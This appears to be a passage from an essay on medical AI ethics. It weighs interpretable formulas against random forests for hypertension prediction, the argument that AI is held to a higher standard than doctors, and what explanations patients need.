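La Cava and colleagues' models for ordinary hypertension are an easy case. The formula was practically as accurate as the forest, so Rudin's rule would exclude the forest, which is consistent with London's argument. Resistant hypertension is harder because the answer depends on the performance measure. The two models were about equal on the error that FEAT is designed to reduce, but the forest ranked patients better. A company that wanted to sell the forest could choose ranking as the measure.

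Rudin's rule permits the forest if it really is somewhat better, but whether a hospital should choose it depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms do. Per 1,000 primary care patients, the formula would find 46 of the 75 with resistant hypertension and raise 20 false alarms. If the forest found 52 and raised 32 false alarms, to use invented figures, it would find six more cases but raise 12 more false alarms. It would then be better only if missing a case did more than twice as much harm as a false alarm.

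Finding six more cases of resistant hypertension might well justify 12 more false alarms. A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary hormone test and some worry, while a missed case could mean years of high blood pressure from a treatable cause. But only about one in five patients with resistant hypertension has the hormone disorder that the test detects, so the six extra cases would include about one person with it. A hospital would also need to know whether doctors would find that person later anyway, and what else happens after a false alarm. If an alarm led directly to surgery, the harm from 12 more false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit of finding six more cases.

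Readability could also change the figures. If doctors recognised six of the formula's false alarms as patients with heart failure and ignored them, 14 would remain. The forest would then raise 18 more false alarms than the formula, and would be the better choice only if missing a case did more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. Rudin argues more generally that people find it hard to combine outside information with a black box because they can't tell what it has already counted. But a hospital would have to measure whether its doctors made such corrections, since people in experiments often failed to use the information they could see.

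Rudin also made a weaker proposal, that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would suit the harder case because it would show hospitals how much accuracy, if any, they gain from the black box. A company could still make only a half-hearted search for an interpretable model, although Rudin hoped the risk of criticism would discourage this. Rudin acknowledged that the stronger rule, if applied too broadly, could drive companies away from useful work, and suggested paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models and then releasing the models to the public.

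### Do people ask more of models than of doctors?

Doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued that people may hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society on similar research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

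Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the double standard argument from two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, because the reasons people give after deciding often don't match the process that produced the decision. The second is that if this is so, nobody should demand more transparency from AI, because people already accept human decisions. Hill disputes the second premise. Human minds work in similar and fairly stable ways, so their hidden processes lead to familiar mistakes. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so their hidden processes may lead to mistakes that nobody expects. Hill's argument rests partly on the fear that AI could destroy humanity, but also on the more ordinary worry that models will discriminate in new and well-hidden ways.

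The Covid-19 networks illustrate Hill's point, since no radiologist would diagnose an infection from the position of a patient's shoulders. But human judgement is less uniform than Hill suggests. Doctors can disagree about whether to treat the same premature baby, and two who agree may have different reasons.

Grote mentions another objection, from Günther and Kasirzadeh, that faults in machines come from people's design choices, so people must be able to examine the design to correct those faults. Developers can change a model directly, for example by removing an input, which hospitals can't do with a doctor's brain. If developers can make a model easier to inspect with few drawbacks, the hidden workings of doctors' minds are no reason not to.

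Researchers can test an opaque model in ways they could never test a doctor. They can run it on 100,000 past patients, change one input and run it again. But a doctor can answer a follow-up question or notice that a patient looks ill in a way the record doesn't show. A model's mistake can also affect more patients than a doctor's, because it can recur in every hospital that uses the model. It therefore makes sense to require different evidence for models and doctors, and more extensive testing for a model that many hospitals share.

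Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already take responsibility for using machines they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners. The comparison is fair as far as responsibility goes. A doctor who orders a scan is responsible for that choice without knowing all the physics, and could be responsible in the same way for using a random forest.

### What patients want to know

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) start from the questions patients may ask. They describe three reasons for asking, and each needs a different answer.

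| Reason for asking | What the patient needs to hear |
|---|---|
| Wants to be certain before a major decision | How accurate the model is, and why the doctor did or didn't follow it |
| Is surprised by the diagnosis | Why the evidence points to this disease and not the one the patient expected |
| Suspects that something is wrong | Why the process is sound, after the doctor has asked what the worry is |

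A list of the inputs a model relied on covers only part of what a patient may want to know. A patient who worries that a company designed the model to sell more drugs won't learn much from SHAP values. LIME and SHAP do explain individual predictions, contrary to Ploug and Holm's claim that explanation methods mostly describe how a model works in general. But even a correct explanation of one prediction may not show why the doctor ruled out another disease.

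Patients who distrust a decision guided by a model may need both an explanation and a way to contest it. Ploug and Holm argue that this could include a right to a second opinion. That opinion would have to be independent to be worth much, so it couldn't come from a doctor who ran the same model on the same record.

A readable formula would make some objections easier. If the blood pressure formula flagged a patient partly because the notes mention hypertension more than 40 times, the patient could point out that many of those notes were about a relative. A doctor could then correct the count and recalculate the result. With a forest, the patient could still ask for a correction and a new prediction, but would find it harder to know which of up to 331 inputs were worth checking. The patient could not learn from either model who paid for it or how well it works for people like them.

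Patients also differ in what they want from treatment. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow its verdicts. They think this duty conflicts with shared decisions between doctors and patients, because doctors can't meaningfully explain how a black box reaches its verdict. Grote would have doctors tell patients in general terms how a model works, because interpreting charts and statistics would burden patients too much.

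Durán and Jongsma think the real danger is lack of choice. Suppose a model ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive, but a patient cares more about avoiding suffering. If the doctor presents only the top treatment, the patient's preference doesn't affect the decision, whether the model is a random forest or a three-line formula. They propose that the software list several suitable treatments, and that the doctor or the software add the risks and side effects of each. The patient could then choose a treatment that offers a shorter life with less pain, even if nobody could follow how the model estimated the survival times.
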